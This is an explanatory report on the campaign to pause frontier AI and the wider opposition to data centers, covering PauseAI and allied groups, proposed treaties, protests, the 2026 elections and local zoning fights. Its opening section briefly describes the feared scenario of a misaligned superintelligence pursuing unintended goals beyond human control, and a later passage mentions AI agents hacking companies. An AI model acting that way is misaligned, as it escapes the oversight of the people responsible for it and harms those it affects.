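# Public opposition to advanced AI and the campaign for a pause

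## What a pause means and how opposition to AI grew

Public opposition to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) comes from two partly overlapping groups. The pause movement consists of a few small campaign groups, such as PauseAI, that want developers to stop building ever more capable AI systems, mainly because their members fear that such systems could kill everyone. The broader opposition is far larger and less organized. It includes residents, unions, parents, environmental groups and politicians who object to nearby data centers, higher electricity bills, job losses or chatbots that harm teenagers. In November 2026, Democrats who had campaigned on pausing or curbing data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, as Scripps News reported in *Voters elected governors to curb data centers*. Campaigners and analysts disagree about whether the broader opposition will advance,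 change or displace the narrower demand for a pause.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. The systems it covers change as the technology advances; in early 2023 the term meant OpenAI's model GPT-4. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans. The usual fear is that a superintelligent system would be "misaligned", meaning that it would pursue goals its makers never intended, and that people would be unable to stop it. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio share versions of this worry, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, while some other critics of the industry dismiss the warnings as part of its hype.

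Data centers matter to this debate because frontier AI needs an enormous amount of computing. A developer trains a model by running calculations on huge quantities of text and other data, using thousands of specialized chips housed in a building with a great deal of electricity and cooling. Serving the finished model to users takes more such buildings. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy who opposes a pause, calls data centers "the prerequisite of frontier AI development" in *Press Play To Continue*. He argues that technical ideas have so far emerged at the edge of what existing computers can handle, so hardware keeps limiting progress. Koopman and Frazier, who criticize construction bans, agree that data centers are a bottleneck. "Pausing data centers is pausing AI," they write in *The problem with pausing data centers*.

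Computing hardware may not stay a bottleneck. PauseAI (2024) expects better hardware and algorithms to cut the cost of training until someone could build a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars. For now, a government that wants to control frontier AI can focus on large data centers and a few chip suppliers. The data centers are also visible to the public, and a resident who has never thought about superintelligence may find one being built nearby.

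### Four things people call a pause

A pause, in the broad sense, is a halt to developing AI systems above some level of capability, either for a set time or until stated conditions are met. People use the word for four different arrangements, and much of the disagreement over pausing comes from confusing them.

The simplest pause is a voluntary halt by one company. It needs no law and could begin tomorrow, but it doesn't bind the company's rivals. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its safety procedures. The campaign site *Do not accept* quotes that pledge and reports that Anthropic dropped it in 2026, arguing that pausing made no sense if rivals kept racing ahead. The site is hostile to the company, but this reasoning is common among protesters too. In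 Enikos' *Stop The AI Race*, a Greek version of an AFP report from a San Francisco protest in November 2026, a former software engineer says that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does.

Under a conditional pause, a company or country promises to stop if the others stop too, so nobody has to go first. In September 2025 two protesters, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet, went on hunger strike outside the office of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and demanded that Google commit to stop releasing models if everyone else agreed to do the same. Four months later a journalist asked the laboratory's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate for a pause that all the other companies joined, and he answered, "I think so." Understanding AI notes that leaving out the details of how a pause would work helped Trazzi's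 campaign bring more people together. But the missing details matter, because a company risks little by making such a promise while even one rival refuses. The strikers' demand also covered only releases, so a company could honor it and keep training stronger models in private.

Under a national ban, a government forbids the work to every company within its borders. The law can target the training of AI systems or the buildings where training happens. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill that would ban data center construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* gives the bill's definition of an AI data center as any site used for AI model development at scale, and also any site that exceeds 20 megawatts of power capacity and delivers 20 kilowatts or more to each server rack. Many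 ordinary cloud-computing facilities fit that definition, so the ban would reach well beyond frontier AI. However, a construction ban would not by itself stop anyone from training a model in an existing data center. A September 2026 petition, Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, asks senators to co-sponsor a separate Sanders bill that, judging by its name, targets the technology itself.

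States, counties and towns have meanwhile passed or proposed their own data center moratoriums, which are temporary bans on approving or building large computing facilities. Most of the local moratoriums have little to do with frontier AI, and a town that adopts one may not object to the same facility being built a hundred miles away.

Critics also apply the objection about rivals to countries. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about extinction risk write, argues that an American moratorium would not slow China. Sanders's bill partly addresses this, because it would also ban the export of advanced American AI chips to countries without comparable safeguards. A comment on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* quotes this provision from the senator's own summary. Leicht doubts that the ban is enough, because supply chains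 move over time and other countries could pool the chips they already own.

This leads to the fourth arrangement, an enforced international treaty. The reasoning, as a speaker explains in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, is that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere, so the halt has to be global. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Verification is a key part of their plan because neither government would take the other's word.

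PauseAI has proposed a similar treaty with numerical thresholds. An international agency modeled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities would have to approve large training runs in advance. The treaty would allow systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their developers could guarantee safety. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or if its developers expected it to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Inspectors would track chips, monitor energy use, visit data centers and chip factories, and reward whistleblowers. The rules would not cover narrow systems, such as software that diagnoses cancer from images.

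No such treaty exists, and Scher and colleagues concede that there is not yet the political will for one. Leicht thinks the industry could move to a single country that refused to sign. The nuclear precedent suggests that agreement could be slow. Nuclear controls came through separate agreements dated from 1956 to 1991, according to the annotations in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It.

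Real proposals often combine these arrangements, as the best-known one did. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", which makes it a joint halt by companies. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They said they were not calling for a pause on AI in general.

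The reasons in the letter were as mixed as the remedy. In a single paragraph, the signatories worried about losing control of civilization to nonhuman minds, about propaganda, and about the automation of all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones." These concerns later separated the pause movement from the broader opposition.

Proposals also differ in how the pause would end. The 2023 letter set a minimum of six months. The pause in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would end when Congress passes a law. PauseAI wants its halt to last until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control, and accepts that this may never happen. In a shorter 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute and its co-signatories called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely.

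### From the open letter to the elections of 2026

The Future of Life Institute dated its letter 22 March 2023 and has since counted 31,810 signatures. On 23 May of that year five members of PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma had founded that month in Utrecht, stood outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, one of them with a placard that read "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable", according to Volpicelli (2023), in *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, a report for Politico. (PauseAI's *About Us* calls this the group's first public action, though PauseAI's early list of protests has entries for London and San Francisco a few days before.)

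In 2025 opposition moved to planning meetings. Hundreds of people attended one in Howell Township, Michigan (population about 8,000), to oppose a billion-dollar data center, and the developer later withdrew. That November, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) described anger at the AI industry in both American parties.

The protests spread in 2026. In March, about 200 people marched on AI companies in San Francisco, where earlier American protests about AI safety had drawn closer to 25. In October, students at more than 50 campuses planned to walk out of class to demand a freeze on data centers and AI development, according to Fox 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze*. In the midterm elections on 3 November, American voters backed restrictions on data centers in nearly all of the local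 contests that trackers had counted. Three days later, a European coalition began two days of action to demand a moratorium on large data centers in Europe, with protests planned at 85 places, according to Tom's Hardware's *Protesters storm Microsoft AI data center construction site* (2026).

The elections are easy to overread because what people think about an issue is different from its salience, which is how much it matters to them compared with other issues. This distinction matters for nearly all the evidence about public opinion on AI. A voter can dislike data centers intensely and still choose a governor based on the price of groceries. KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, an Associated Press report, describes many winners who had promised to restrict data centers, but adds that the subject was not among the top issues for most voters.

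Poll results can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites two polls. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent said that AI and data centers had played a crucial or major part in how they voted for Congress. A Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters before the election also found strong opposition to data centers, but the issue ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. The polls covered different voters at different times, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But the ranking is probably the better guide to how much voters care about the issue, because a voter can call any number of things a major factor but has to choose between them in a ranking.

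### What it would mean to be overwhelmed

The worry that the larger opposition will overwhelm the smaller one predates these elections. In November 2025 Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who had moved into AI safety, told the AI publication Transformer that an alliance with wider anti-AI groups would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstood the problem. His example in the article, *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, was data centers' water use, which many safety advocates think local campaigners are wrong about.

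The broader opposition to AI could overwhelm the pause movement in several ways. It could outnumber the movement, take attention, money and recruits from it, change what "pause" means in law, or discredit the demand for a pause by association.

The campaign for a pause turns out fewer people than the opposition to data centers. According to Understanding AI, the March protest in San Francisco was the largest AI safety protest in American history, but a single township planning meeting had drawn as many people six months earlier. *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, a Common Dreams opinion piece by supporters of a call for such a moratorium, reports that more than 500 organizations have joined that call. When Trazzi's group protested again in San Francisco in mid-November 2026, after an election season full of anger at AI, about 150 people came. The pause movement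 looks bigger when measured by the 134,015 signatures on the 2025 statement against superintelligence, but signing a statement takes much less effort than attending a protest.

It is much less clear whether the broader opposition takes people and money away from the pause movement, because it might also supply them. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who believes in extinction risk, went to a London march in February 2026 that PauseAI had organized with a left-leaning group, Pull the Plug. He complained afterward of a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" that he did not want to support. But a resident who protests over well water and stops when the developer gives up was never going to join the pause movement, so the movement has not lost a recruit. Anecdotes like Hazelden's can't settle the question, which would require membership figures, budgets and press coverage over time.

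Leicht expects the interests with bigger constituencies to settle the details of the bills, so that a domestic ban passes and the treaty is delayed. If he is right, "pause" will come to mean a freeze on construction, whatever PauseAI wants it to mean. The statutes' scope, expiry dates and any provisions on other countries will show whether he is.

The call for a pause and the politicians who support it can discredit each other. Leicht fears that moderate lawmakers will treat the pause as a fringe idea because of the politicians who now champion it. Brian Merchant, a writer on labor and technology, told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of existential risk was "alienating among certain people on the labor left." Polls and experiments can detect this, if they measure what people think of a demand when they learn who else supports it.

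These questions can have different answers. A movement that is far outnumbered may still write the technical clauses of a treaty, since few people angry about electricity bills will care how the drafters define a training run. It may also gain members, donations and supportive senators from the backlash, yet end up with a law that blocks a data center in Ohio without restricting the training of the next model.

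## The case for a movement that asks only for a pause

The campaigners' argument for a pause begins with how bad the outcome could be. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill every person on Earth. The book's supporters hope to march on Washington over this danger. On the book's pledge page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, they say they are not exaggerating for effect and describe AI companies as racing ahead "while having no idea what they're doing."

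The claim about the companies' ignorance probably supports a pause more strongly than the claim about certain death. Someone can doubt that superintelligence would kill everyone and still object to building it before anybody knows how to make it safe. When the designer of the pledge page promoted it on LessWrong in *Conditional Kickstarter for the Don't Build It March*, one commenter gave the book's central claim less than a 50 percent chance of being true but was still inclined to march. Even a 10 percent chance of extinction, the figure on that placard in Brussels in 2023, would be enough to stop most other projects.

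The campaigners want a treaty because they don't expect any single company or country to stop while its rivals keep going. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* cites the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. These precedents show that governments can agree to give up a technology, but they were easier cases, since no government was counting on blinding lasers for economic growth.

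Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, argue in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a fundraising post from mid-2026, that a politician who accepts all this may still do nothing. They describe a member of the European Parliament, Saskia Bricmont, who agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. In the comments, an Australian volunteer recalls a politician's aide claiming that no constituent had ever raised AI with the office. PauseAI wants to get constituents to raise it. Quiet diplomacy might achieve a pause without public pressure, and da Rui and Fournes concede that countries reached a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it. They reply that companies and governments have far stronger incentives to continue with AI than they had with cloning.

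Fournes and da Rui call the pause an instrument and would switch to a better one if it appeared. But they write that a movement "cannot rally behind a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options." Yet in its own proposal, PauseAI also favors banning the training of AI on copyrighted material and making developers liable for crimes that people commit with their systems. Many artists want the copyright ban for reasons unrelated to extinction.

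PauseAI has also changed its position on countries pausing alone. As recently as February 2025, its proposal urged individual countries, especially the United States, to pause immediately, though it held that a long pause would have to be global. Da Rui and Fournes now describe the demand as a treaty and "never a unilateral pause", because critics can reply that China would win if only the West paused.

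### The groups and their demands

The main groups agree on the danger but differ in how they word their demands and how they try to win them. In the table, AGI means artificial general intelligence, or AI at roughly human level.

| Group | Demand | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A global halt to training the most powerful general AI systems, under a treaty | Local chapters, protests, emails and visits to politicians |
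| PauseAI US | A pause on AGI | Volunteer meetings with congressional offices, small protests |
| Stop AI | A permanent ban on superintelligence | Civil disobedience, such as blocking the doors of OpenAI's office |
| ControlAI | A halt to the race to superintelligence | Briefings for politicians |
| MIRI | An urgent international pause on frontier AI | Research, draft treaties, the march pledge |
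| Future of Life Institute | A prohibition on superintelligence until experts and the public agree to lift it | Open letters with famous signatories |
| Stop the AI Race | A promise by each company to pause if the others do; since November 2026, a treaty between the United States and China | Marches on company offices |

A pause on frontier AI would stop the next model, while a prohibition on superintelligence, read literally, would let companies keep building stronger models until someone decided that the next one might be superintelligent. The looser wording also attracts more people. The first signatories of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement included the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the entrepreneur Richard Branson, according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers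 and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. They would probably not all agree on a limit for training runs.

PauseAI has very little money for what it is attempting. Da Rui and Fournes report that it operated in more than 15 countries for three years on less than $600,000 in total, and they expected the money to run out in October 2026. They estimate that it needs $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to expand as planned. About 200 people apply to volunteer each month, and the French chapter, the first to support itself, has more than a hundred paying members. They describe the organization's overall size only as "thousands of supporters and volunteers." PauseAI could not count how many people took part in a campaign until 2026, when it first used an online tool for emailing politicians.

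PauseAI US is a separate organization with three employees. Its organizing director, Felix de Simone, described it to Transformer as a big tent for people with various worries about AI who agree with its proposed solutions. ControlAI works more closely with parliaments. But PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* mentions that ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, has also argued in TIME for a global movement against superintelligence. MIRI mainly asks supporters to contact their representatives and pledge to march.

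### Why PauseAI avoids the label "anti-AI"

The label is partly just inaccurate, since PauseAI's treaty would leave narrow systems alone. But PauseAI's leaders mostly avoid it for strategic reasons.

Da Rui and Fournes draw on the social movement strategist Bill Moyer, who thought that lasting movements need four kinds of participant. Citizens treat the concern as normal, organizers bring them together, reformers work inside institutions, and rebels force attention to the issue from the margins. Da Rui and Fournes class PauseAI as an organizer, MIRI and ControlAI as reformers, and groups that build on general hostility to AI as rebels. PauseAI holds protests to show how many people care, and it wants them to look mainstream. Da Rui and Fournes note that parts of the industry try to portray opponents of data centers as saboteurs or foreign plants, and that a group that looked like a rebel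 would lose its credibility in the same way. They are also wary of violence at the edges of the anti-AI scene and refuse to ally with anyone they expect to encourage it.

To keep the message consistent, PauseAI's chapters adopt a common charter, and the central organization can revoke their right to use the name. Chapters refer important press requests to a communications director.

PauseAI can keep its demands narrow more easily than it can control why people join. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the post, estimates that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. When someone raises data centers in a conversation with politicians, his chapter steers it back to extinction. But PauseAI also uses those other concerns to recruit. Its 2026 campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" starts with employment and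 works up to catastrophe, and it organized the London march of February 2026 with groups concerned about present-day harms.

### Persuading the people who build AI

Michaël Trazzi began his hunger strike outside Google DeepMind partly because he had attended a brief PauseAI protest and found it too easy to ignore. He told Transformer that protesters put pressure on a company by coming every day and "actually being annoying." He and Sheremet continued for two and a half weeks, according to Understanding AI, and stopped for health reasons before Google agreed to anything. Trazzi still considered the strike a success and thought support from Google employees was crucial.

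His best evidence is that Hassabis later said "I think so" at Davos. Stop The AI Race, the campaign Trazzi founded, presented this as movement on the strike's main demand when it invited people to a second San Francisco march. The organizers added that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said at Davos that he would "figure something out" if it were only him and Hassabis. Neither man made a specific commitment, and Hassabis may have held his view before the hunger strike. PauseAI had also made the request before the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, when *Tomorrow, the largest AI safety protest ever* asked companies to "be vocal about supporting a pause in principle".

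The hunger strikers could not report any change in Google's practices, but a smaller request to the company may have achieved one. Sixty politicians signed an open letter from PauseAI UK to Hassabis, and the TIME article about it established that Google DeepMind had not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Da Rui and Fournes mention this only in a footnote, and the timing doesn't prove that the letter caused the change.

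Trazzi turned to Anthropic next, with the march of about 200 people on 21 March 2026. "We didn't try to have the largest anti-AI protest possible," he told Understanding AI. He wanted a demand that company leaders and employees could support, and his main audience was the staff who had joined Anthropic believing it would scale up its models responsibly.

The idea makes some sense, because a company can ignore protesters outside its office more easily than researchers who are hard to replace and can object internally, resign or talk to the press. Fournes proposes a harsher version. He wants to protect whistleblowers and make AI work unattractive so that companies find it harder to recruit, according to Future Humanism's account of his interview with MIT Technology Review.

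Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, goes further and tells people publicly that joining an AI company is morally wrong. Her development director, Alvaro Cuba, defends this in the comments on the PauseAI post, arguing that people who announce such jobs on Twitter otherwise hear only praise. Others there call her attacks personal and unfair, and one of her targets complains that they make it hard for other safety groups to work with PauseAI US. Elmore's approach relies on shame, while Trazzi's relies on employees feeling that the marchers are on their side, and the same employee is unlikely to respond well to both.

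Neither approach has much evidence behind it so far. The most striking case of an employee changing the debate came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) quotes Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, describing it as the moment when "suddenly the message clicks". Tens of thousands of people signed up to the British campaign within days, after a run of stories about AI agents hacking companies. Coxon had apparently helped bring in more supporters than years of marching had, which supports the idea that insiders matter, but nothing suggests that protesters persuaded him to leave Anthropic.

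By November the campaign had shifted its demands from chief executives to heads of government. On the 14th, Stop the AI Race held its fourth demonstration since March, with rallies in about 20 cities. It demanded that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping negotiate a ban on superintelligence when they met the following week. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* quotes Clémence Peyrot, director of PauseAI's French branch, as saying that people cannot trust companies to guarantee their safety.

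### The march that needs 100,000 people

The March on Washington pledge takes the opposite approach from Trazzi's. Its organizers want a treaty banning superintelligence, and they will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge to come. Large marches can be powerful, they explain, but small ones "can send the wrong message." The threshold also means that people who pledge don't risk ending up at a small march. If too few people pledge, the organizers will pursue other strategies.

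The page's designer, who was not speaking for MIRI, expected such a crowd to show politicians that they would not be "a lonely dissident" if they spoke up. He saw little value in some commenters' proposal to start with 10,000 people in San Francisco. He thought no city had more than a few thousand people already likely to come, so even a crowd of 10,000 would require recruiting from the general public, which would cost about as much as recruiting 100,000. The smaller event would also require asking famous supporters for favors that he wanted to ask for only once.

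The count was 711 when he wrote in early 2026 and 1,056 by the end of May, about 1 percent of the target. At that pace the march would be decades away, though both figures predate the surge of interest in September. Some sympathetic readers blamed the wording. One had pledged despite disagreeing with the book, and suspected that the page's "we believe" statements put off many others who just didn't want anyone to build superintelligence yet. Another objected to the claim that a ban in one country would be useless, arguing that an American slowdown of even a few months might matter a lot if it came at the right moment. The designer also guessed that a protest this large "necessarily needs to be a bigger tent."

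### Whether a narrow demand can draw a crowd

His guess is a version of the main objection to the approach, which is that too few people are frightened of superintelligence to make up a large street protest. Elmore suggested another problem in 2024, when she said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting."

Trazzi's supporters can respond by pointing to people like the writer Robin Sloan, who joined the San Francisco march of 11 July 2026 because he admired the precision of its demand for a conditional pause. He writes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) that he would have stayed at home if the theme had been "AI BAD". A specific demand can attract people whom a general complaint would repel, and a company can accept or reject it.

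Even so, the July march also drew people with concerns other than extinction. In *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, Trazzi expected about 200 marchers from 13 groups and quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that half of the participants came from "random anti-data-center-type groups." If both figures were right, only about a hundred marchers shared Trazzi's main worry.

Anger at AI grew during 2026, but the San Francisco crowds did not grow much. About two dozen people attended a Stop the AI Race rally outside Dreamforce, a software industry conference, on 17 September (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). The rally was on a Thursday morning, which may have reduced turnout. On 14 November, 150 people came, fewer than in March, though the November protest was spread over many more cities, including Paris, where about 100 people took part. Katia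 Bravo, a Berkeley student at the November rally in San Francisco, wasn't discouraged by the campaign's limited reach. According to Enikos, she told a reporter that if everyone keeps whispering together, it will make a lot of noise.

London is the better test, because the surge in September gave PauseAI UK a large pool of interested people. The group's first protest, in 2023, consisted of Miller and one other man. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the group led hundreds of people from near the BBC's offices to Downing Street. The placards were about extinction and AGI. In Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, a marcher called Chris conceded that the danger sounded "very crazy and very science fiction", and asked for an immediate moratorium on training larger systems. The narrow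 message can therefore draw hundreds of people, but even if every marcher had signed up in September, fewer than one in twenty of those who signed up that month came.

Da Rui and Fournes explained this kind of gap before it appeared. They cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Everyone who applied to take part believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their friendships with other participants and their experience of organizing. On this view, PauseAI should get people onto the street by putting them into local groups where they know each other, and training some of them to start more groups, rather than by broadening its demand. That takes staff, and the September surge arrived just as the organization's money was due to run out.

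They also argue that crowds move a politician less than a number of constituents who write in, all ask for the same thing and will remember the answer at the next election. They expect the decisive moment to come with some shocking event, and they want an organization ready to use it. Fournes is at least 80 percent confident that with ten times the resources PauseAI could build a large movement in under two years. He was asking for donations when he wrote that, so his confidence is weak evidence. The reply to the objection is still reasonable, because a legislator in a close race may care about a few hundred persistent letter writers. It works less well for a treaty, which needs such pressure on governments in several countries at once, and PauseAI had no organized presence in Asia.

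Trazzi's campaign has backed more than one demand. Stop the AI Race was one of 18 partner organizations behind the student walkout of 20 October 2026, according to Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. The other partners included a nurses' union, the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Evitable, a group run by David Krueger, who helped organize the March protest. The protesters called for a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress, as reported in KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). That demand was much looser than the treaty Trazzi asked for three weeks later.

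## What the broader opposition wants and why

Much of the broader opposition wants things that a town board, a utility regulator or an employer could grant without deciding how dangerous superintelligence would be. Its members often attend the same protests, but they disagree about whether to stop data centers or get a better deal from them.

### How a local fight works

The fight over a proposed billion-dollar data center in Howell Township lasted less than three months, from the first hearing to the developers' withdrawal. The developers needed the township to rezone the site, 1,077 acres of mostly farmland about 54 miles from Detroit. Planet Detroit (2025) reported that the township's planning commission makes a recommendation, the county's planners have 30 days to add their own, and the township board then decides. Each stage included a public meeting where opponents could turn out.

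Nearly 200 people had joined a Facebook group about a proposed data center in Howell Township before the first public hearing (Rajkovic 2025, *Howell Twp to Hold Public Hearing on Proposed Data Center*). The planning commission had to move the 23 September 2025 hearing to a high school auditorium. "Normally we have like three people at our meetings," its vice chair told the crowd. Spokesmen for the project promised that electricity costs would not rise and that the water supply would be sufficient. But nobody would say which company the data center was for, and Forrester (2025, *'The Fight's Not Over'*) described this secrecy as by far the biggest concern of the night. After more than seven hours, the commissioners voted unanimously against the proposed rezoning, which would have required changes to the township's master plan for land use.

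That vote was only a recommendation, and the board had reasons to ignore it. Township officials had estimated that the project could bring in $20 million to $30 million a year in tax, according to ClickOnDetroit (2025). Refusing the project also risked a lawsuit. When another Michigan township, Saline, turned down a data center that same month, the landowners and a company linked to the developer sued within days. They alleged exclusionary zoning, the shutting out of a lawful land use, which the state constitution forbids.

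In November, the opponents asked for a six-month moratorium, with a petition signed by more than 400 township residents, according to The Livingston Post's *In packed meeting, people push Howell Township planners to recommend moratorium* (2025). The developers offered to build on no more than half the site and to repair any well the project damaged. The Livingston Post's *County planners give thumbs down on data center rezoning request* quotes a resident who objected that well owners would have to prove the project was at fault. The county's planners then voted unanimously against the rezoning too. One of them told the audience that the backers had quietly asked for part of a main road to be moved, according to Rajkovic (2025) in *Livingston County Planning Commission Denies Zoning Request for Data Center*.

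On 20 November the township board adopted the moratorium. By then residents had learned that Meta was behind the project. One trustee, Shane Fagan, told an unhappy crowd that the farming families who owned the land should be able to sell it to anyone they wanted. Mathews (2025), in *Data Center Moratorium Enacted In Howell Township*, reported that the moratorium applied only to future requests. But the township's attorney later told Planet Detroit that the board could still have rezoned the land, but the developers would have needed a waiver to proceed.

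The developers withdrew the night before the board's scheduled vote on 8 December and said they would honor the moratorium while the township wrote its rules. They may also have wanted to avoid a refusal, which would have stopped them from reapplying for a year. Prebenda (2025), one of the organizers, called the withdrawal "a tactical pause" and urged people to come to the meeting anyway. In May 2026 a developer in another Michigan township, Washington, also withdrew and said it would wait for local rules, according to Planet Detroit (2026).

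The Dutch town of Zeewolde went through a similar fight several years earlier. In February 2021, Meta proposed a data center on 410 acres of farmland that would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town's 22,000 people. Social Change Lab, which studies protest and sympathizes with this campaign, tells the story in Truthout. Officials had negotiated with Meta for two years while keeping its name out of public records. Residents and farmers petitioned against the project and Extinction Rebellion activists occupied the council building, but the council approved it.

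The campaigners lost locally but won nationally, because part of the land belonged to the state. Their allies in parliament pressed ministers not to sell it, and the Dutch Senate blocked the sale. The government also suspended new projects of this size, and a local party opposed to the data center won the next council elections. Meta had abandoned the project by July 2022. The Netherlands later restricted data centers larger than 70 megawatts to two designated sites.

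Meta abandoned its planned data center in Zeewolde four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so hostility to chatbots can't explain the opposition there. The Dutch residents objected to secrecy and to giving scarce renewable electricity to a foreign company. Howell's residents made some of the same complaints four years later, when AI had become the main reason for building data centers.

### Water and electricity bills

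Water comes up more than almost anything else at these meetings. Nearly two-thirds of the speakers at Howell's first hearing mentioned it, according to Understanding AI. Understanding AI also cites an analysis by the climate publication Heatmap, which found that water was the most common reason for local opposition in press accounts. Christie Compton, a protest organizer in Breckinridge County, Kentucky, told WKU Public Radio (*As data centers spring up in Kentucky, local organizers rally citizens*, 2026) that not everyone in the county had city water, and that she didn't want anything that might harm the supply for "our people, animals, and agricultural crops."

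The complaint about water is exaggerated for the country as a whole, because data centers use little compared with factories, farms or leisure, as Understanding AI points out. But a national comparison doesn't show whether a particular town has enough water. A data center proposed for Imperial County, in the California desert, could take 260 million gallons a year from the Colorado River, or about 700,000 gallons a day. In Uruguay, campaigners went to court in 2022 to find out what Google was planning and learned that the data center's cooling system would use 2 million gallons of drinking water a day, from a supply already under severe strain. According to Truthout, the project went ahead only after Google agreed to make it smaller and cool it without water.

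Residents who depend on wells are right to ask where a data center's water will come from and how much it will need on the hottest days, although this doesn't mean that AI is depleting the country's water. A developer can answer the complaint by changing the cooling system, and people who dislike the project for other reasons then need a different argument.

The complaint about electricity bills is better supported by evidence nationally. Utilities sometimes spread the cost of new lines and equipment for data centers across all their customers. In Indiana, households paid 17.5 percent more in utility bills in 2025 than the year before, according to a Citizens Action Coalition analysis reported by Fortune (2025). The coalition campaigns against data centers, and its figure doesn't show how much of the increase data centers caused. Some companies have promised to cover their own costs, but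 many voters don't believe them.

### The populist right

Humans First organized the first nationwide protests against data centers. Its chair, Amy Kremer, was an early leader of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009, and helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The group wants local control over data centers and protection for ratepayers and natural resources. It also wants to end "eminent domain and corporate welfare for Big Tech", according to a press release quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *Conservative group calls for transparency, local input on data centers* (2026). Eminent domain is the government's power to take private land for public use.

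Humans First has an unusual origin for a Tea Party revival. Two people from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that researches the dangers of AI, incorporated it in January 2026, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. The center also gave it a loan. The two had developed the idea with Joe Allen, a former editor on Steve Bannon's show War Room, who thinks Silicon Valley wants to replace God's creation with its own. The group began with left and right wings, but in April it became purely conservative under Kremer, and Allen left over the split.

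Allies of the AI industry call Humans First "astroturf", a fake grassroots movement. Its funding gives the charge some support, since the group had not repaid the loan by late summer and Kremer would not say how large the loan was. The charge fits the protesters less well. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, the residents fighting a local data center who spoke to Transformer knew little about Humans First beyond its name. (Transformer shares a major funder with the Center for AI Safety.) The residents included Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties. They chanted "We want water, not AI!" in a rainstorm, according to The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But*.

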